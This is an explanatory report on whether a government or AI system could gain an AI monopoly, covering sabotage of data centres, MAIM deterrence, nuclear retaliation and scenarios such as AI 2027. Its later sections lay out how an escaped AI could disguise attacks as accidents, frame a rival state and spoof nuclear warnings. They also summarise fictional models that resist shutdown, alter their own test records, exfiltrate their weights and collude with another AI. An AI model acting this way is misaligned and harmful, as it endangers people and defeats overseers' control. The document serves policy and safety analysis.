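The leader might also continue development despite the attacks, by using underground data centres or spreading its training across many sites. Delaney answers that AI compute is still highly centralised and that hardening it would take money and time, and China could catch up in the meantime. China could also hide a backdoor in an American model, or claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to let the model run its weapons, which would make its advantage much less valuable.

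Sabotage that causes only a temporary delay may be enough to prevent a monopoly. A six-month setback would wipe out most of the American lead over China. But the United States could sabotage Chinese projects in return. If each side delayed the other by six months, the gap between them would stay the same, and any third country with a serious AI programme would gain six months on both.

Sabotage also gets harder as dangerous systems need fewer chips, because some of them could survive the loss of every large data centre. The forum post *The Dangers of AGI* adds that if last year's open-weight model can help build this year's dangerous one, capabilities will soon stop being centrally controlled and start "popping up randomly".

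A leader needs more than a surviving copy of its model to stay ahead, though. Suppose it has a million chips running automated researchers and an attack leaves it with 10,000 hidden chips. It still has its best model, but only 1 per cent of its research workforce. Sabotaging large data centres could therefore prevent a monopoly long after it could no longer prevent dangerous AI. MAIM's supporters want to prevent both, but only preventing a monopoly bears on whether one system could stop all the others.

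Relying on sabotage also means leaving one's own projects exposed. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies, because rivals who can monitor a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less need to bomb it. But weaker security would also let a thief copy the model weights. A government or AI that wanted a monopoly would instead harden its sites and hide its best work, and rivals might take that as their signal to attack.

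### Threats that could start a war

The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction that relies on preventive sabotage. That reliance makes it much less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait for decades without launching its missiles because its threat to retaliate remains effective. A threat to sabotage a superintelligence project works only until the project succeeds, so each government would have to keep asking whether this was the last month in which an attack would work.

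Fear of retaliation might keep China from attacking. Delaney points out that strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside present norms, though cyberattacks are not, and that data centres are so closely tied to the rest of the economy that an attack might look more aggressive than the attacker intended. The United States might also mistake a sincere threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. But Delaney thinks that most Americans would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China could make it easier for the United States to back down by accepting limits on its own AI.

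*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. If that is right, states will threaten each other whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and the useful work is to make those threats less likely to end in war. This is a good answer to people who think that states could decline to threaten each other.

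Some proposals aim to remove the reason for states to threaten each other over AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint on both sides, mutual assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience. If a country expected its armed forces, power grid and government to withstand what a rival did in its first year with advanced AI, it would have less need to attack beforehand. But resilience is hard to plan for when nobody knows what the weapons will be, and both countries could pursue it while preparing to sabotage each other.

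### The proposal to strike Chinese data centres

Much of the writing on MAIM assumes that the United States is ahead. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration who is now at CNAS, considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. His *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, examines what the two countries would do if AGI existed or was imminent.

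Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. A state with AGI would need to find tasks that AGI could do better or more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail to find them. He lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. A loss of control could hurt the state with AGI as much as its rivals, and so could political upheaval if people lost their jobs or their trust in government.

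A preventive attacker would fear the military route most, and it is also the hardest to assess. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives the usual examples of AI "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an opponent or sensors that reveal where its nuclear weapons are. It adds that, almost by definition, nobody can predict exactly what such a weapon would look like. Delaney also distinguishes being able to defeat any opponent from being able to do so with negligible losses. A leader with only the first ability might decide that crushing China wasn't worth the lost trade and growth.

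Stokes divides the future into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI, and in the second, one is close to it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved, which is the same problem that red lines have.

The report's summary recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against Chinese AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also discussed military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including before it was finished. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

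*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But Stokes also called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He was asking the government to plan for strikes, not to carry them out.

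The reaction was still hostile. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to strike data centres over how China might use them in future. *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, quotes Hartung and concedes that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argues that discussing such strikes openly is itself harmful.

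Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, went further and threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American homeland, the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 reports in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu doesn't speak for the government. But China's intercontinental missiles are built mainly to carry nuclear warheads, and the United States might respond before it knew what an incoming missile was carrying.

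Stokes's own argument weakens the case for a preventive strike. If a country needs years to turn AGI into power, its rival can use those years to copy the technology or adapt to it. A strike makes sense only if a country can turn AGI into power quickly, and the attacker would have to be very sure of that to risk a war with China.

The strikes would also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, though the American government could get most of those cut off by pressuring their owners. For a state with allies and legal authority, such pressure is cheaper and safer than anything on the ladder.

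### When the attacker is an AI

MAIM assumes that both the attacker and the target are governments. If an AI system tried to suppress its rivals, the victims would first have to work out whether a government was behind the attempt.

| Kind of campaign | Whom victims would probably blame | What they could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Run for a state | That state | Its economy, armed forces and leaders |
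| Run from a state's territory without its consent | The host state, at least at first | The host's data centres and trade |
| Disguised as accidents | Nobody, or the wrong country | Nothing, until they found the attacker |

An AI working for a state could draw on that state's army and laws. If it attacked rivals, the state would face the same retaliation as for any other attack, because it would matter little to the victims whether a general or a program had chosen the targets.

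If a country lost control of an AI it hosted, its government would want to stop the AI's attacks, but admitting that it couldn't would invite other countries to do so. Some governments already claim a right to use force against attackers in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them, as the United States did when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014. The host government might also not know that the AI was carrying out attacks. Anthropic took seven months to find one of the break-ins by its model, even though nobody had been trying to hide it.

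A government that was secretly running the campaign could make the same excuse. The victims could test it by demanding that the host switch off the data centres involved and let inspectors in. An innocent host has good reason to agree, while a guilty one would have to give up the system its bid depended on. The test isn't perfect, because an innocent host might refuse for fear of falling behind its rivals, and a guilty one might offer the wrong data centres.

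Threats against the host's cities might work on its government even if the AI ignored them. States could also threaten the chips and electricity that the AI itself needs. *The Dangers of AGI* observes that a system that depends on massive data centres is easy to switch off, while one that fits on a laptop is impossible to contain. An AI that had to monitor and attack projects all over the world would need a great deal of compute, and so would have a lot of hardware to defend, at least until it had eliminated those projects.

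A covert campaign would avoid retaliation for as long as nobody recognised it. If each of the 86 data centres in Epoch AI's tracker had a serious accident once in ten years on average, there would be about nine accidents a year. If those accidents were independent, five or more would happen in the same month only about once in a thousand months. An AI could add an occasional accident without much risk of detection, but disabling dozens of sites at that pace would take years, and their owners would be rebuilding meanwhile. Quietly corrupting training runs would attract less attention, because developers would blame their own engineers first.

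The AI's choice of targets could also give it away. If every leading project but one kept failing, investigators would look at the one that didn't. The AI could hide the pattern by damaging some of its own maker's sites, though this would harm the AI too. It could also leave evidence that pointed to another country. MAIM would make this easier, since governments that expected sabotage from each other would already have a suspect. If American investigators initially thought China was 16 times as likely as an escaped AI to have attacked a data centre, they would need evidence that was 16 times as likely if the AI had done it as if China had, just to consider the two equally likely. In the meantime, their government might retaliate against China, in which case the AI's single attack would have led to damage to two of its rivals.

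### Would rivals unite?

States that knew they faced the same attacker would have strong reasons to cooperate, but they could be slow to do so. Stalin preferred a pact with Hitler, and allied with Britain only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, almost two years into the war.

If a suppressor attacked all its rivals at once so that none could warn the others, it would also give them a common enemy. Its best option might be to do so much damage in the first attack that an alliance would have little left to fight with, but the attack would have to succeed at nearly every site.

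The AI could also try to divide its victims by offering one of them protection, medicines or a share of power. A weak state might gain more from such an offer than from helping the United States and China keep their lead. Governments might also hold back from destroying the AI because they hope to capture it. Before joining forces, they would have to show each other evidence of the attacks, some of it from spies and secret laboratories. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. A channel that both sides trusted would make it easier to form alliances. It would also help the two countries avoid wrongly blaming each other, because each could quickly deny an attack and offer proof.

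### Responses short of nuclear war

A government's fastest defence is to cut most of its international internet links, which it can do within hours. Iran did this for about a week in November 2019. Disconnecting would keep out new attacks over the network and make it harder for copies of the AI to coordinate. However, it would not remove copies already inside the country, and it would soon hurt banks, airlines and suppliers.

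Governments could also shut down data centres, cutting the power by hand if the AI controlled the software. The American government could order the five companies that own most of the world's compute to shut theirs down. This would disrupt the ordinary business software that runs in many of those buildings, and no government would want to switch off its own AI while its rivals kept theirs running. If the AI had hidden chips elsewhere, such as 10,000 in a warehouse, a general shutdown might even help it by stopping everyone else's projects. It would then need to gain an unbeatable advantage before people judged it safe to turn the power back on.

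An embargo would be slower. Other countries could refuse to send chips, spare parts or fuel to a host country that would not act against the AI, and could freeze the bank accounts the AI used to pay its suppliers. These measures would hurt a state running a long campaign, but an AI that already had what it needed could ignore them for years.

Conventional strikes would take effect immediately, and the Gulf attacks of 2026 suggest that they need not be very sophisticated. They would work best if the attackers had located the AI's main data centres and the host country was too weak to defend them or had agreed to the attack. But most of the largest data centres are in the United States, and many of the rest are in China, so bombing them without permission would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

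## Whether an AI could escape nuclear retaliation

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and two of them, the United States and China, also have most of the world's AI compute. A government about to lose its independence could threaten to destroy a suppressor's data centres, the power stations that supply them and, if a state was behind the attack, that state's cities. Being much richer or more advanced gives little protection against such threats. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, but they still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do. A country that outgrew the rest of the world could have the same trouble with every nuclear power at once.

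*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, counts a military advantage as decisive only if it removes the rival's ability to retaliate. The United States might eventually win an all-out war with China, they write, but it won't risk losing a major city to do so. The leap in military power would also have to be sudden, because rivals could otherwise build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. Katzke and Futerman add that if nuclear-armed states saw their deterrent failing, they might launch the kind of preventive attack that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) predicts, hoping the war would stay limited.

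A suppressor would therefore have to defeat its rivals' second strike, their ability to retaliate after an attack. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to do this. The attacker could destroy all the weapons at once (what strategists call a "splendid first strike"), cut the links between leaders and their weapons, or shoot down the missiles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably survive all three.

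### Finding and destroying the weapons

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, usually in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that computers had already weakened both methods by making warheads more accurate and improving sensors. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces.) By their estimate, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Two such warheads per silo would destroy about 96 per cent of silos. Better AI adds little to the threat to silos, since they don't move and satellites can see them. It could make more difference against hidden weapons.

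Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea is full of other noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. An AI could combine faint clues from sonar, satellite radar and instruments that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and direct a large fleet of underwater drones. But defenders could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys or sabotage drones that came too close. Russia and China also tend to keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect.

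Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, however, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never found enough of them to make a first strike safe. One missed submarine could ruin an attack, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

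Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places. AI has a better chance of finding these, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. An attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position if it can bombard everywhere the launcher could be. Suppose a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion. The launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cut the delay to 10 minutes, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres, but doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple it. The defender can also hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or attack the satellites, and most of this needs no advanced AI.

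Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts how drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia hit strategic bombers in June 2025, even though Moscow had long insisted that such an attack could bring a nuclear response. An AI could help to plan similar raids and guide the drones. To protect their bombers, air forces can spread them over more airfields or send them up at the first warning, since crews can turn back if the alarm is false. Losing its bombers wouldn't disarm Russia, because its submarines and missiles would remain.

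AI can also help a country hide its nuclear launchers. Edward Geist of RAND argues that no sensor network could give an attacker complete knowledge. Karadeniz's (2025) review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. A much more capable AI might see through most of these tricks. But if a dummy truck gives off the same heat and radar signals as a real launcher, even a perfect analyst can't use satellite data to tell them apart. The AI would need another source, such as a stolen maintenance record.

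A state may feel threatened long before an attacker can find all of its nuclear weapons. RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear war in 2017, and the resulting paper warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security" (quoted in Government Executive, 2018). The paper treated superintelligence as an extreme case with limited relevance to nuclear warfare, so its warning is mainly about much weaker systems.

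### Missile defence and command networks

Any missiles that survive still have to reach their targets. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect them, predict their paths and hit them while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, and perhaps design lighter and more agile interceptors.

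The other side can respond by launching more missiles and decoys, which often cost less than interceptors. It can also stage misleading missile tests, so that an AI trained on them learns the wrong signs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences. A worldwide shield would take years to build, and the states it was meant to disarm would see it being built.

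Interfering with nuclear command, control and communications might be faster. This network detects attacks, informs leaders and carries their orders. The American version has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some command bunkers in other countries may be safe even from a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy sees cyberattacks as the most plausible way for AI to weaken such networks, and also the hardest to assess. An intruder might only need to delay the launch order long enough to destroy the weapons.

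The tests in which AI models broke into simulated company networks are weak evidence that AI could break into military networks with several backups, some of them barely digital. An attacker would probably need to stay inside such a network for a long time, and a defender who noticed the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was starting. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network. It could practise on a copy, but making an accurate one would require knowing closely guarded secrets.

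Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Cutting communications with such forces could cause the launch the attacker wanted to prevent.

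### Why near-success is not enough

Suppose a country has 200 warheads, a little fewer than Britain, and the suppressor has a 98 per cent chance of stopping each one. It could do this by destroying 80 per cent before launch, blocking the orders to half of the rest and shooting down 80 per cent of those that remain. On average, 200 × 0.02 = 4 warheads would still get through. The chance that none does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent.

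| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 98% | 4 | 2% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of escaping retaliation completely, the suppressor could let through no more than about one warhead in 3,900. It would have to meet that standard against every nuclear power it attacked, probably at the same time.

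The table unrealistically assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and a common fault in the command network would matter even more. Suppose an AI has found a flaw with a 90 per cent chance of blocking every launch, and that if it fails, other defences stop each warhead with a probability of 0.8. An average of four warheads would still get through, but the attacker would now have about a 90 per cent chance of escaping completely and a 10 per cent chance of being hit by around 40. An attacker willing to take that risk therefore has reason to look for one shared weakness, so a defender should make sure its submarines, trucks and silos don't depend on the same software.

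Strategists disagree about how much it is worth to destroy only part of an enemy's arsenal. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. At the other extreme, some of the optimists described in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, as long as the attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it.

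### A sudden leap

If AI improves faster than states can develop countermeasures, Winter-Levy expects dangerous periods in which a first strike looks more feasible. Covering the oceans with sensors would be slow and visible, but a better way of analysing data it already had could give a country an advantage overnight, perhaps without its rivals noticing. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also warns that a large lead in AI could undermine the threat of retaliation.

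Fearon is more sceptical. In Perry World House's summary, he argues that AGI will make neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence possible, partly because nobody can test either under real conditions. The defender also has too many cheap options, including decoys, random movements and networks with no outside connection. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon's argument about testing also applies to a superintelligence. It might need far fewer experiments than people do, but it couldn't work out where a submarine turned last night if no sensor recorded it.

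Other obstacles apply mainly to governments. A president told that an AI had located every Chinese warhead might not believe it, or might refuse to kill millions of people on its advice. Armed forces would need time to change their plans and train. An AI acting alone wouldn't have these hesitations, but a splendid first strike might take hundreds or thousands of warheads. The AI would have to get them from a state or find another way to disarm its rivals.

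### Threatening an AI with nuclear weapons

Nuclear threats might not deter an AI that did not care about the people of its host country. It could also keep copies of itself in several countries, so no single strike would destroy it. Four warheads could kill millions of people if they hit cities, which would be a catastrophe for a state, but an AI might accept that loss because most of the world's large data centres would still be standing.

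An AI's surviving copies would still need chips and power to run a worldwide campaign, so a large enough nuclear attack could end the campaign by destroying chips and power stations, even if some copies survived. The threat of retaliation would be more likely to deter an AI that needed to keep control of the world than one that could hide for years and start again.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of achieving its goals if it waits, a 60 per cent chance if it attacks its rivals and nobody responds with nuclear weapons, and a 10 per cent chance if it attacks and somebody does. It does better to attack whenever it puts the chance of a nuclear response below 60 per cent. If hidden chips and spare generators raise its chance of success after a nuclear response from 10 to 25 per cent, it will attack whenever it puts the chance of that response below about 86 per cent. And if it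 expects its developer to shut it down soon, so that waiting offers only a 5 per cent chance, even a certain nuclear response won't deter it.

The AI would also have reasons to doubt the threat. A nuclear strike on a data centre in Virginia is an attack on the United States, whoever controls the computers, and American forces might retaliate. China would have to risk its own destruction to stop an AI that the American government might also be trying to stop. If the American government agreed to an attack on data centres on its territory, conventional bombs would be enough to destroy them.

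Nuclear threats are most believable when a country's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. A suppressor that only spoiled training runs, leaving borders and elections alone, might never seem to threaten either. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after losing bombers to Ukrainian drones. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2025. That war did not become nuclear either. A government that expected to be permanently at another's mercy might act differently, but it would have to recognise the danger while most of the damage still looked like technical trouble. Nuclear weapons are therefore a much better defence against invasion or open coercion than against quiet sabotage.

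### Launching early or without orders

A government that fears losing its weapons can launch them as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. This policy, known as launch on warning, makes accurate attacks on silos less useful, because the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. But it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

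An AI that could corrupt warning systems might not need weapons of its own, since a convincing false alarm could lead two rival countries to attack each other. The war could set both countries' AI projects back by many years, but it would probably also ruin the chip factories and power grids that the AI needed.

Governments can also let commanders who lose contact with their leaders launch without further orders. This makes an attack on the command network less effective, but it also lets more people start a war by mistake. Winter-Levy thinks countries worried about AI may delegate launch authority, send fewer signals and move their launchers faster, all of which make accidents more likely. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation altogether. That is easier for a country whose submarines are secure, because it can wait to find out what happened. AI that seemed able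 to find submarines would make waiting seem riskier, even if it couldn't find them all.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution, called for human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command network, including any parts that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, and China abstained.

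When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to start an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The list of outcomes in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) doesn't mention control of nuclear weapons.

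The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent spoke of "major military actions" in general, not nuclear weapons in particular. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

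These promises could make an accidental war less likely, but they would do little to stop suppression. A government could keep its word and still have a president approve a first strike that an AI had planned, and the promise wouldn't bind an AI outside human control. Kimball also warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. An AI that controlled what the warning screens showed could steer the president's final decision. Ruling that out would require checks on the command systems, but RSIS notes that nuclear-armed states have consistently been reluctant to disclose any details about them.

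## Scenarios, war games and forecasts

An author who writes a month-by-month scenario of a bid for AI monopoly has to decide who has the chips, who finds out about the bid and how they respond. If the story works only when somebody acts absurdly, the theory behind it probably has a gap. War games test what people or AI models do when an organiser gives them roles and rules. Neither method can show how likely an outcome is, because a scenario follows only one branch at every turn and a player's best move in a war game depends on how the designer keeps score.

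### Removing rivals by law and by merger

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its leading company, OpenBrain, has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the Chinese company DeepCent has 10 per cent. The other American developers are about six months behind OpenBrain. In September 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person but is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. Researchers find signs of this, and the story splits into two endings.

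In the race ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds a successor loyal to it. The successor encourages an arms race with China, but in 2029 it and the Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. That system has no rivals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. The monopoly comes from a merger, much like the bargain between AIs described in *Paths to singleton*, rather than from one AI disabling the other.

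In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead while it builds safer systems. To protect the project, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He closes the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has half the world's total. The companies' leaders accept this in return for a share of control.

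China is much harder to deal with. At first, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow it by about 25 per cent. Once hundreds of thousands of AI agents are working on the attacks, the slowdown rises to 40 per cent. At that rate, 12 months of work takes 20 months. So even with superhuman hackers and five times as much compute, the United States only delays its main rival, and this ending also leads to a deal.

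### Three companies a month apart

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the two main changes are that OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland helped choose the events, so the new scenario is not an independent check on the old one.

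DeepCent starts more than six months behind but steals the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model. In the summer of 2027, a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in a hospital, and Congress tightens oversight of AI companies. By September, Agent-4 expects its makers to discover that it is misaligned. It could copy itself out of the building, but it would have little compute, no allies and no excuse if anyone caught it. Instead, Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, lets the next Chinese theft succeed.

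DeepCent's own model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. It talks to the stolen Agent-4 without DeepCent's staff knowing, and the two form a joint organisation of several hundred thousand copies. Each depends on the other too much to betray it.

In the United States, a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4, and Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph. The government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 shares its makers' goals, but Agent-4 has altered its own records, and the results are unclear. The president orders Agent-4, OpenBrain's best model, shut down anyway. China freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud companies around the world. The US government then sells most of the compute of OpenBrain, which had led the race, to its competitor Elaris.

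Agent-4 now helps its rivals instead of suppressing them. On 5 November it arranges for its weights to leak onto the internet, then offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries who fear American domination. The United States threatens trade restrictions against any government that runs Agent-4, and offers 15 per cent of its AI compute to countries that let inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. Many governments put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

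Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and Elara-3 will soon overtake them. On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States retaliates only against Iran's drone infrastructure, so the world war the two AIs were hoping for becomes unlikely. They offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the Earth and the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

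A new system, Consensus-1, will enforce both this secret deal and a public treaty on AI. To do so, it has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips and limits how fast anyone can develop AI. One system then controls rival development, but several powers have agreed to this and share the proceeds.

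The weak point is the months before Consensus-1 takes over, when intelligence agencies can only hope that they have kept hidden compute below 5 per cent of the total. Five per cent of the world's stock in March 2026 would be about a million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as a developer needs to pre-train a leading model.

### What turns a monopoly into a bargain

| | Race ending (2025) | Slowdown ending (2025) | Three companies (2026) |
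|---|---|---|---|
| Closest American rivals | About six months behind | About six months behind | One month behind |
| Agent-4 | Stays in use | OpenBrain shuts it down | Escapes before the shutdown |
| American rivals | Fall behind | The government closes their projects | One absorbs the others |
| Chinese AI | Merges with Agent-4's successor | Makes a deal | Allies with Agent-4 and makes a deal |

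The one-month gap matters mainly because a president who can switch to Elara-3 loses much less by shutting down Agent-4. The assumption of a small gap has held up fairly well, since five models from three American companies were within about eleven weeks of each other in October 2026.

Agent-4 also resembles the declining side in the bargaining model. It can do great damage now but will soon be too weak to threaten anyone, so it has to fight or settle quickly. It might have less need to settle if it could break into nuclear command systems, but the scenario assumes that neither misaligned AI has done so.

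The terms of the deal depend heavily on what each side wants. If the two misaligned AIs cared only about how much of space they got, a 10 per cent chance of getting all of it would be worth the same to them as a guaranteed 10 per cent. They should then accept any larger share, and a less humane negotiator might have offered 15 per cent. They get 75 per cent because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small certain share to a gamble.

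The deal also needs a promise that Elara-3 can't break once it becomes superintelligent. Consensus-1 provides one, but only because the AIs can build a system whose goals they all trust. The author assumes that making AI safe is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, that AI is better at persuading people, and that the American government reacts somewhat more competently. One reader doubted the last assumption and guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people, rather than four, to produce such a reaction.

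Kokotajlo finds the scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and "won everything", or a third world war might have broken out. The author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse, and chose the branch in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. A small change in the story could therefore bring back the monopoly.

Iranian drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, which came close to one detail of the scenario, though the strikes were not meant to slow down AI. A scenario can help identify a vulnerable target even if it is wrong about why anyone would attack it.

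### Concentration without an attack

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. Across the scenarios, CFG varied whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI.

In one ending of "Plateau", a leading American company makes a breakthrough in 2027. Competitors hire away its researchers, and within four months an open-weight developer has a model about as good. People remove the model's safeguards and use it for a wave of automated hacking. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they can't recall the copies already circulating. Training the breakthrough model takes more than 50 times that many operations, but if training efficiency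 improved sixfold a year, developers could produce an equally capable model below the limit in two to three years.

In "Big AI", by contrast, crises over deepfakes lead the United States to restrict open models, investors demand closed ones, and a few companies come to dominate the market. In one ending they control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. This kind of concentration comes from regulation, investment and control of chips, so it needs no sabotage and gives nobody an obvious reason to retaliate. But several companies remain, and any of them could still build a rival system. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so the number of endings of each type doesn't indicate how likely that type is.

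### War games with human players

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises, in which people play out the arrival of advanced AI. Kokotajlo writes that sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens "quite often" in these exercises, though he gives no count. This pattern is one reason he takes the three-company scenario seriously. The organisers also wrote the scenarios, so both may rely on the same assumptions about how fast AI improves and what it can do.

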